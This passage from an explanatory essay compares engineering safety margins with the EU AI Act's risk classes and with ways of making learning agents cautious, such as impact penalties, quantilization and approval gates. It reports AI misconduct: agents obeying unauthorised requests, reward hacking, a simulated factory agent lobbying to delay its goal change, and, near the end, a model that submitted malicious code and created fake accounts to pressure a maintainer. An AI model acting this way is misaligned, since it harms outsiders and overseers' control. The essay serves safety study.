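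The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, and it has a financial reason to decide that it does. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites an estimate, made for the Commission in 2021, that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. Much of that cost depends on whether the product is exempt. To discourage unjustified claims, the law requires exempt providers to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. These requirements make doubtful exemptions easier to find, but only when someone checks the records.

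### A threshold for general-purpose models

A language model that can write poems, sort CVs and plan chemical experiments has no single purpose, so the Act classifies general-purpose models by what they can do. The upper class contains models with "systemic risk", whose providers must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission, the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and reaching it cost tens of millions of euros in early 2025.

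Computing power, like a simple safety factor, is easy to check but only loosely related to risk. If a better training method produces the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation, a model that would have used 5 × 10²⁵ operations needs only 5 × 10²⁴ and is no longer presumed to belong in the upper class, though its risk is the same. Legislators partly allowed for this by letting the Commission amend the threshold and put a model with equivalent capabilities or impact in the upper class regardless of the computation used to train it.

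### The 2026 postponement

The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week before that date:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

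The main reason was that the risk classes were ready before the means of complying with them. Companies can show that they meet the requirements by following official technical standards, which the Commission requested in 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many countries had also been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

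The new law changed the boundaries between risk classes as well as the dates. AI that a product uses solely for convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component. It still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the maker describes its function as a convenience. Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which will have equivalent rules under machinery law. The Union also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and brings the number of banned practices to nine, by the Commission's count.

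A high-risk system that is on the market before its new compliance date can stay there without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Providers can also keep selling new units of the same model. Building codes are often lenient with existing structures too, but software is usually easier to alter than a finished bridge. A provider might also put off a useful improvement to keep the exemption.

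The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press service stressed in *AI Act* (2026) that they maintained the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. Civil society groups instead urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The European Commission defends the high-risk category as narrow, calling its scope "limited and proportionate" in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Nobody can yet settle this dispute by counting the harm prevented, because the high-risk duties have never applied.

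### How many systems are hard to classify?

Several studies have tried to estimate how many systems belong in the high-risk class, and all of them left some systems unclassified. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) used drafts of the law and classified 18% of systems as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the high-risk share would be 58%. These figures are a poor guide to the present law because the sample came mainly from industry and was skewed towards Germany, and because the study predates the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

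The institute's newer study used the final text. Its researchers collected public descriptions of 628 German AI startups and sorted their products with the help of a language model and legal experts. They could not classify 69 of the startups, or 11%. One sold battery-analysis software that may perform a safety function, depending on where customers install it. Similarly, software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, because the turbine is critical infrastructure.

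Of the other 559 startups, 142 were high-risk, or 25.4%. The institute concludes that this greatly exceeds the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the two figures measure different things. The institute counted a startup as high-risk if any one of its products was, and the startups had about four uses of AI each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, the chance that a startup had at least one would be

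$$1 - 0.93^{3.9} \approx 25\%$$

High-risk uses probably cluster in certain firms, so their true share is likely above 7%, but the result doesn't show that the Commission was wrong. The researchers also ignored the exemption, which would lower the figure.

Classification is difficult even for the people who build AI systems, who know more about them than outsiders can learn from a website. Schnitzer and colleagues gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online tool that led them through the legal questions. In the first group, 11 people each classified a system of their own while researchers watched. Of the ten who answered a later survey, only half said they felt confident using the tool by themselves. In the second group, 21 of 67 people reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether other EU laws required an outside assessment of their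 product. Answering it requires knowing the details of some 20 other laws.

Some people in the first group also misread the list of banned practices, and considered possible misuse of their system instead of its intended use. The study measured confidence more than accuracy, so we can't tell from it how many of the 78 reached the wrong class. It also took place before the Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Guidelines on the high-risk class were due by February 2026, but the Commission only published a draft in May.

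The main advantage of a risk class over a calculated margin is that it is easier to apply, but regulators have to develop that ease through practice. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast the AI Act with the EU's rules for medical devices, which also sort products into classes but have been applied for decades.

### Classes that developers set for themselves

The largest AI developers set their own risk classes based on a model's capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "critical" threshold if it could open entirely new routes to such harm, and OpenAI then requires the safeguards during development as well.

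Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for its third safety level, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. Boeing had kept the lower rating for MCAS based on an assumption about pilots, whereas Anthropic accepted the burden of safeguards that might be unnecessary. This is a sensible default when too few safeguards could do much more harm than unnecessary ones.

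The developer still writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides what the results mean, and it can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy separated the measures the company would take on its own from a stricter set it recommended for the whole industry. Competition gives developers a reason to write policies this way, since a company that adopts safeguards alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. But under such policies, the safeguards for a given capability can weaken while the capability stays just as dangerous.

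## How could a learning agent carry a margin scaled to the stakes?

A system's risk class determines which precautions its developer must take before release. That class stays the same after deployment, though the agent may make thousands of choices a day, some trivial and some serious. A designer who wants the agent to match its caution to the stakes of each choice has to build that into how it chooses.

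### What bears the load in a policy?

The agent's policy takes the place of the rod. The load is how difficult a situation is for the policy, so a delivery robot that learned on dry roads at noon faces a heavier load on ice at dusk. Resistance is the hardest situation the policy can handle without doing harm. Variability covers the spread of situations and the policy's inconsistency. The consequence is the harm done when the policy fails, which may be a scratched kerb or an injured child.

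This approach lacks a common unit. Kilonewtons measure both the load on a steel rod and the rod's strength, but nobody has a scale for adding up the risks from ice, darkness and a badly worded instruction. So it isn't clear what a safety factor of 2 would mean for a whole policy.

A narrower comparison works for an agent with a penalty on risk. Here the load is the extra reward that a harmful action offers over a safer one, and the resistance is the extra penalty it carries:

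$$\text{factor} = \frac{\lambda \times \text{extra risk}}{\text{extra reward}}$$

The delivery robot's short route offered 3 more units of reward than the long one and carried 3 more units of risk. When λ is 2, the penalty for the extra risk is 6, which is twice the extra reward, so the safety factor is 2. The robot would still take the long route if it underestimated the extra risk by almost half. This factor applies only to the choice between the two routes, so the long route could still be unsafe.

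Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) was an early attempt to bring safety reserves into machine learning. It defines harm as an outcome whose loss exceeds some threshold, and safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harm. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, while epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are partly unknown. Ordinary training minimises average error on past data, so it deals only with risk.

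Varshney lets θ stand for whatever the designer doesn't know, such as which patients a diagnostic model will serve. *R*(*h*, θ) is the risk of model *h*, and *R*\*(θ) is the lowest risk that a designer who knew θ could achieve. The designer then picks the model that makes one of these two quantities as small as possible:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta\,\big[R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big]$$

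The first corresponds to a safety factor and the second to a reserve expressed as a difference. As with the rod, they can lead to different choices. Suppose the best achievable error rate is 1% at one hospital and 10% at another. Model A errs in 3% of cases at the first hospital and 11% at the second, and model B in 1.5% and 14%. A's error rate is at worst 3 times the best achievable rate and B's is 1.5 times, so B is better under the ratio rule. But A's error rate is at most 2 percentage points above the best achievable rate, while B's is 4 points above it at the second hospital, so A is better under the difference rule.

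Neither rule specifies how wide a range of θ the designer should guard against. Varshney and Alemzadeh note in a later version of the proposal, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), that society and the field of application often set the acceptable level of harm. For example, people put up with far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aircraft.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, reaches a similar conclusion using bridges as an example. He asks how a designer who divides the strength of steel by 3 knows that 3 is enough. The steelmaker can supply good data on how much the strength varies, and weather records help with estimating loads, though less so for extremes. But wind, deck and traffic can also interact to cause swinging that neither formulas nor simulations predict reliably. Holtman says engineers therefore rely on a "safety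 culture", the written and unwritten rules by which a profession makes decisions that science alone can't settle. The aircraft factor of 1.5 fits this description well.

His own design for an AI that runs a car factory includes a 5-metre zone around its computer, with a penalty if anything enters. He says choosing such numbers raises the same problem as choosing the 3. Designers of learning agents have little precedent for choosing λ, unlike bridge engineers, who can draw on generations of bridges.

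### Four ways to hold an agent back

An *impact penalty* charges the agent for changing the world. In the version by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the agent also estimates how well it could still pursue a set of other goals. If *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the reward it could still collect for goal *i* after action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

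$$\text{score} = \text{reward} - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Breaking a vase lowers *Q*ᵢ for every goal that involves the vase. The designer doesn't have to list these goals, because randomly generated ones worked in five small grid worlds. Five goals were enough in the one world where the researchers varied the number. Dividing the penalty by the agent's total ability also gives λ a natural scale. In these worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, which reduced every *Q*ᵢ to zero. Finishing therefore scored 1 − λ, and an agent with a λ above 1 never finished.

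The other three methods limit how far the agent can act on a possibly mistaken estimate of reward. Suppose a trusted policy, perhaps one that imitates people, takes a harmful shortcut one time in 10,000. The agent wrongly estimates that this shortcut earns 5 units more reward than any other action.

A *KL penalty* charges the agent for departing from the trusted policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the trusted policy's. Developers use this penalty when they train language models on human feedback because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a model that pursues the learned reward alone may exploit its errors. The objective, and the policy that maximises it, are

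$$\text{average reward} - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{trusted}}), \qquad \pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{trusted}}(a)\,e^{\text{reward}(a)/\lambda}$$

When λ is 1, the agent takes the shortcut 1.5% of the time. Halving λ raises that to 69%. A designer who lowers λ gradually could therefore see the agent's behaviour change little at first and then a great deal.

*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed, puts a ceiling on such increases. The agent ranks the trusted policy's actions by estimated reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would take them:

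$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{trusted}}(a)}{q} \ \text{ for actions in the top fraction, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. With a *q* of 0.1, the agent takes the shortcut at most once in 1,000 times, however much it overrates the shortcut. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the institute where Taylor worked, explains that the expected cost is also at most ten times that of the trusted policy.

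Under this bound, *q* could rise with the stakes. Suppose the shortcut does $10,000 of damage and is the trusted policy's only harmful action, so that policy loses $1 per decision on average. If the owner accepts an expected loss of $10 per decision, *q* can be as low as 0.1. If the damage is $100,000, *q* has to be 1, which means the agent copies the trusted policy. At $1 million, even copying exceeds the accepted loss, so the agent should not make the decision.

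The bound is only as good as the trusted policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a policy would come from, and warns that adjusting *q* may seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Repetition also weakens the bound. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of three steps with a *q* of 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted policy.

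Finally, *pessimism over models* means that the agent keeps a set Θ of models that fit its data and judges each action by the worst of them:

$$\max_a\,\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \text{value}_\theta(a)$$

A larger set makes the agent more cautious. Varshney's robust objectives have the same form. A common simplification is to subtract λ standard deviations from the average estimate. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does something similar for language models, subtracting λ times a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. In the earlier example, the harmful shortcut had an estimated advantage of 5. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 4 and the agent knows the value of its other actions exactly, it avoids the shortcut once λ exceeds 1.25. The rod's design strength is likewise set a certain number of standard deviations below its mean strength. Even with a single λ, the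 deduction is larger where the agent knows less.

Holtman points out that penalising uncertainty encourages the agent to gather information, but also to pressure the people around it to behave more predictably.

The caution parameter of each method could also depend on the situation:

| Method | Most cautious setting | What a local version would do |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | Very high λ: the agent does nothing | Charge more for the same side effect in a hospital than in a warehouse |
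| KL penalty | Very high λ: the agent copies the trusted policy | Allow smaller departures on medical questions than on poems |
| Quantilization | *q* of 1: the agent copies the trusted policy | Use a larger *q* where a bad action would do more damage |
| Pessimism | Very large Θ: the agent avoids the unfamiliar | Guard against more models where a mistake would cost more |

Only the impact penalty measures an action's effect on the world, and it does so in terms of lost options, which may not match what people care about. A KL penalty is as large for an unusual but harmless phrase as for an equally unusual dangerous one.

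### One λ for two actions

Suppose an office agent faces two situations. In the first, it can take a routine action with a reward of 1 and an impact of 0.1. In the second, it can take a dangerous action with a reward of 50 and an impact of 5. Doing nothing scores zero, and the designer wants the agent to take the routine action and refuse the dangerous one.

| | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 12 |
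|---|---|---|---|
| Routine action | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Dangerous action | 25 | 0 | −10 |

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) give a general formula in which an action loses to the safe default once λ reaches the action's gain in reward divided by its impact. That ratio is 10 for both the dangerous action and the routine one, so any λ high enough to block the dangerous action also blocks the routine one.

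A local λ can. Let λ be 5 in the first situation and 20 in the second. The scores are then 0.5 and 50 − 20 × 5 = −50, as the designer wanted. But a single λ of 5 gives exactly the same scores if the dangerous action has an impact of 20 instead of 5. In general, for any fixed λ₀ above zero,

$$\lambda(s) \times \text{impact} = \lambda_0 \times \left[\frac{\lambda(s)}{\lambda_0} \times \text{impact}\right]$$

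The bracket is a rescaled measure of impact. Turner and colleagues' formula already contains such a rescaling, because the total ability it divides by varies between situations. So a designer who knows the right λ(*s*) has in effect already worked out the stakes in each situation. Measuring those stakes is the hard part of using a local λ, since the mathematics is easy.

The example also shows why the designer's original numbers can't all be right. Fifty routine actions bring a total reward of 50 and a total impact of 5, the same as the one dangerous action. Someone who accepts the fifty but refuses the one must think that its reward is overstated, that its impact is understated, or that concentrated harm is worse than the same amount spread out. If concentrated harm is worse, a different measure is needed, such as the square of the impact. This gives 0.01 for a routine action and 25 for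 the dangerous one, so any λ between 2 and 100 allows the first and blocks the second. If the doubt is about the reward, an upper bound on it would help, as in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. With rewards capped at 10, any λ between 2 and 10 works.

Writing λ(*s*) separately can still be useful in practice. Building codes keep the characteristic load distinct from the factor applied to it, so that weather services can revise the load and code committees can revise the factor. But if λ depends only on the situation, it gives both actions the same weight when they are available at the same moment, so the designer also needs a value for each action.

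If the designer sets a limit on danger instead of a penalty for it, training can determine the penalty λ(*s*). *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* explains that the right value is zero in a safe state, finite at the edge of safety and infinite in a state where the agent can't satisfy the limit. But the designer still has to define the limit, which again requires a measure of danger.

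### Fixed and changing caution in experiments

Overman and Bayati compared a fixed λ with one that responds to results. After each step, their rule is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + \text{step size} \times (\text{harm} - \text{target})$$

where harm is 1 if the agent has just hurt something and 0 if not. With a target of 0.225 and a step size of 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.0775 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.0225. The two balance when 22.5% of steps do harm.

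They tested this on a grid of 120 cells where eight species become plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent earned reward for approaching a goal and did harm by entering occupied cells. The fixed-λ and changing-λ versions both used Turner and colleagues' kind of penalty. With the changing λ, the agent earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed λ of 0.2, at nearly the same rate of harmful steps (22.9% versus 22.5%). Its rate of harmful steps also varied much less between runs.

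Runs of 70 steps show where the difference came from:

| | Animals harmed | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed λ | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer, changing λ | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter, fixed λ | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter, changing λ | 55 | 12 | 36 |

The fixed λ was too lax in summer and too strict in winter. But over the two seasons, the agent with the changing λ harmed 116 animals, while the agent with the fixed λ harmed 107. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm the right trade-off because each occupied cell held fewer animals. Their rule, though, equalises only how often the agent does harm, so a step that harms one animal counts the same as a step that harms ten.

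They also tried the rule on text adventures in which a language model could lie, steal or betray its way to a higher score. In one game, *Pendragon Rising*, the agent without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 30.0% and scored 435 points. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 8.2% and the score to 332. An agent that always chose the least harmful option scored 250. In another game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of points. These tests didn't compare the rule with a fixed λ, so they show that it comes close to its targets, but not that it beats a well-chosen constant.

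The rule has a mathematical guarantee, provided that a high enough λ always makes the agent fall back on a harmless default. If λ starts at zero, the average rate of harm over *T* steps is at most

$$\text{target} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}/\text{step size} + 1}{T}$$

where λ_safe is the value that forces the default everywhere. If λ_safe is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the guarantee for a 5% target allows 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 11,000. That may be acceptable for small harms. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and the reason is easy to see: an agent that starts with a low λ becomes more cautious only after doing harm.

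Zhang and colleagues trained agents to learn a λ for each state in advance. They used eight simulated tasks in which robots had to reach targets, press buttons or move fast without hitting obstacles or breaking speed limits. In the hardest tasks, agents with a single λ seriously broke the limits, while a standard method for learning λ(*s*) made agents too cautious. Both also oscillated during training. Zhang and colleagues' method achieved high reward with few violations across the tasks. Unlike the standard method, it adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and it trains the network that supplies λ(*s*) towards a calculated target value.

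Maps of the learned λ help explain the result. With the new method, λ rose around an obstacle as the robot sped up, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The standard method learned the local margin badly and rated nearly the whole area as dangerous at high speed, which made the margin nearly uniform again.

Other experiments deal with agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Such an agent may overrate actions that the recordings don't contain. One remedy, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty during training of

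$$\lambda\Big(\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{recorded}})\Big)$$

which is large when the agent values some other action well above the recorded one. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, replaced the single λ with a λ(*s*) that rises where the policy makes the recorded actions too unlikely and falls where it stays close to them. They did the same for TD3+BC, a method that penalises distance from the recorded actions directly. The average scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, were:

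| Base method | Walking and running, one λ | Walking and running, λ(*s*) | Mazes, one λ | Mazes, λ(*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 85.9 | 94.9 | 49.0 | 67.8 |
| TD3+BC | 83.4 | 93.1 | 22.0 | 46.0 |

Part of this gain arises because the new versions also concentrate on the better recordings, but a separate comparison of fixed and local coefficients favoured the local ones. The benefit depended strongly on the data. For TD3+BC, the average score rose from 63.1 to 82.0 on recordings of a mediocre policy, but only from 104.8 to 105.0 on recordings of an expert. These scores measure task success, so they show that local caution sacrifices less performance but do not show that it prevents more harm.

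Caution that depends on uncertainty doesn't always help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a small language model to write summaries. Raising the KL penalty coefficient λ kept the model closer to its starting point but also limited how much it could improve. Penalising disagreement among three reward models gave a win rate of only 6.1%, while suppressing only the updates where the reward model seemed unreliable gave 60.0%. Using larger reward models in the group of three didn't help, possibly because similar models make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

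Designers can also relax the penalty over time. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), dividing λ by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on worked better than keeping it constant. Periodically replacing the trusted policy with the current model worked better still. This second method carries a safety risk familiar from the space shuttle, because each reset makes the drift so far part of the new baseline.

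It also matters whether uncertainty loosens or tightens the margin. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weighted the penalty by how certain the old model was in each state, so the new model could depart further where the old one was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty for teaching a model to add longer numbers. An engineer does the opposite and adds margin when a load is unfamiliar. Exploring more under uncertainty makes sense when a wrong sum does no harm, but the same rule would be dangerous for an agent that handles payments.

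### Asking before acting

Agents that use software tools often have a simpler kind of local margin: they ask a person before taking certain actions. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when small models should hand a step to a larger one, sorts actions by how reversible they are and how many people or files they affect:

| Tier | Kind of action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Only reads information | Searching a calendar |
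| R1 | Reversible, with little impact | Saving a draft, renaming the user's own file |
| R2 | Visible to outsiders, or affects money or privacy | Sending an email to an outsider, sharing a file |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Deleting a file permanently, deleting emails in bulk |

The tier depends on both the tool and the details of the action, so reading one record and exporting thousands can fall into different tiers. The study presents these tiers as labels for research, not as a security standard.

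*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a product can use such tiers. The agent carries out low-risk actions and logs them. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. For high-risk or irreversible actions, it stops until the user approves. In effect, λ is near zero for the first tier and infinite for the last unless a person approves the action.

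*Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system that browses the web and writes code, follows a similar rule. A language model reviews proposed actions and requires approval for any that are irreversible or could do harm, such as submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase. *WebGuard* (2025) has a model rate the severity of actions on websites. Minor, reversible actions that affect only the user, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, get the rating "low".

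Reversibility is only part of the stakes. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) scores agents on the likelihood and severity of harm from actions taken without permission. An agent gets 3 points for no risk, 2 for possible mild harm, 1 for either likely mild or possible severe harm, and 0 for likely severe harm. As in the carmakers' standard, greater severity can offset lower likelihood.

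The same cost-benefit reasoning that van Dantzig applied to dikes can show when a question is worth asking. Suppose an interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention, the agent is wrong once in 100 times, and the user would catch every mistake. Asking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $50. If the user catches only half the mistakes, the threshold rises to $100. People who have approved a long series of harmless requests may read the next one less carefully, so asking about everything could make them less likely to catch the most harmful mistakes.

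*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives learning from the user's behaviour as one way to reduce interruptions. An agent would stop asking about web searches, for example, if the user always approved them. That is reasonable for searches, but a run of approved payments would be weak evidence that the next one is safe, just as 24 successful flights were for the shuttle's next launch.

Without such a gate, an agent may not become more careful as the stakes rise. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in scenarios that included requests from people with no authority to make them. The agents complied in 45.9% of runs when the request was reversible and its effects stayed with the user, 34.0% when it involved intermediate stakes, such as sending messages or deleting things, and 44.8% when it moved money or gave away credentials such as passwords.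 The requests differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes. Still, aircraft designers must make a failure 100 times rarer for each step up in severity, and the agents' compliance rates show no similar pattern.

So it matters who assigns the tier. *Magentic-UI* leaves the judgement to a language model, which can take the circumstances into account but may misjudge them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* uses a fixed table that assigns a tier to each type of action. Anyone can check such a table, but one based only on the type of action would give the same tier to an email about lunch plans and an email containing a company's unpublished accounts.

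## Where does the analogy with learning agents break down?

If an engineer overestimates a beam's strength, the mistake doesn't make a storm more likely to hit that beam. An agent's mistakes matter more, because it compares many plans and carries out the one with the best score. A plan can score well because it is safe or because the agent has underestimated its risk.

### Choosing among mistaken estimates

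Suppose an agent has *N* plans that are all equally risky. Its estimate of each plan's risk contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero, so the estimates are right on average. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, it picks the one whose risk it has underestimated most. In standard deviations, the average size of that underestimate is

$$m_N = \int x\,N\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

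Here φ(*x*), the density of the normal curve, describes how likely the agent is to underestimate a given plan by *x*. The power of Φ(*x*) is the probability that the agent underestimates all the other plans by less than *x*, and the factor *N* is there because any of the *N* plans could be the most underestimated.

A designer might allow for errors by rejecting every plan whose estimated risk is less than three standard deviations below the acceptable level. A plan that is only just too risky then gets through about once in 740 times. With more plans to choose from, this margin of three standard deviations disappears:

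| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the chosen plan | What is left of the margin | Chance that at least one plan passes, if all are just too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | −1.9 | almost 100% |

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. The version in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bid often comes from whoever overestimated the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites auctions in which groups of three or four bidders made some profit and groups of six or seven lost money. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the curse to overfitting in machine learning, where a model looks better on the data it was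 fitted to than on new data.

The table assumes the worst case, in which all the plans are equally risky. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If the true risks vary as much as the estimation errors do, the agent underestimates the risk of the safest-looking plan out of 1,000 by an average of 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3.2. That plan is also, on average, 2.3 standard deviations safer than the average plan. Searching can therefore find safer plans while making the agent overconfident about their safety.

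The effect is also weaker when all plans share the same error, because a shared error doesn't change their ranking. But an agent that underestimates the danger of ice on every route won't discover the mistake by comparing routes.

### Why an agent's own local margins are exposed

A local margin is supposed to be larger where the agent knows less. If the agent estimates how much it knows, the search can exploit errors in that estimate as well.

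Suppose again that an agent chooses among 1,000 equally risky plans, and that its risk estimate for each has a true error of one standard deviation. A uniform margin of 3 leaves the chosen plan's risk underestimated by 0.2 on average. Suppose the agent instead sets each margin at three times its own estimate of the error, and that it estimates the error at 0.5 for a random half of the plans and 1.5 for the rest. The margins are then 1.5 and 4.5, which still average 3. But the plans with the smaller margin look much safer, so the agent almost always picks one of them. The risk of the safest-looking one is underestimated by 3.0 on average before the margin is added, and by 1.5 after.

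*Decision System Engineering* makes the related point that ranking options by noisy scores favours those with biased scores, and that a fixed pass mark admits too many options from the group with the noisier scores. An agent's estimates are likely to be noisiest in unfamiliar situations, where caution matters most.

A fixed table of action types can also contain mistakes that a search can find, but the agent's optimism about a particular plan doesn't change the entries.

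### Correcting the estimates or limiting the search

A Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards the average of all plans:

$$\text{corrected risk} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \text{average})$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true risks and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the average risk is 10 and both τ and σ are 1. The lowest of 1,000 estimates will be about 5.4, but the true risk of the plan with that estimate averages 7.7. The formula halves the estimate's distance from 10, which also gives 7.7.

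That requires knowing τ and σ. A designer who believes τ is 2 gets 6.3, which is still much too low. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to such assumptions after selection, and propose a version that depends on them less. The best correction also depends on whether the goal is to estimate the chosen plan's risk accurately or to choose the best plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the purpose matters in this way for randomized experiments.

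Another remedy is to check the chosen plan with fresh evidence. Mudd and colleagues trace the curse in online experiments to using the same data to pick a winner and measure its effect. If a second estimate has the same margin and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that any of the 1,000 slightly too risky plans passes both checks is about 0.2%, compared with 74% for one check. The second check loses this advantage if it shares the first one's errors, or if the agent can keep submitting variations until one passes.

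Designers can also limit the search. An agent that considers only ten plans has a 1.3% chance of finding one that is slightly too risky but still passes. Quantilization, which picks at random from the better actions of a trusted policy, has a similar purpose. But limiting the search also makes the agent miss good plans. If τ and σ are equal, the best-looking of ten plans is only 1.1 standard deviations safer than average, compared with 2.3 for the best-looking of 1,000.

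Designers can sometimes remove an agent's reason to search for loopholes. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and earns more from petrol cars than from electric ones. After six steps, people want to change its goal to electric cars, but the agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for a delay. When each round of lobbying delayed the change by two more steps, the change never came. Holtman expects an agent with enough at stake to look for loopholes in any penalty on manipulation, so he instead gave the agent a bonus that exactly offset what it would lose from the change. It then never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. The method needs an exact calculation of that loss, and Holtman says it doesn't always remove the incentive completely.

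### Who judges the stakes?

A local margin also depends on someone recognising when the stakes are high. Two investigations of incidents in 2026 give reasons not to leave that judgement to the agent.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through hacking exercises with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

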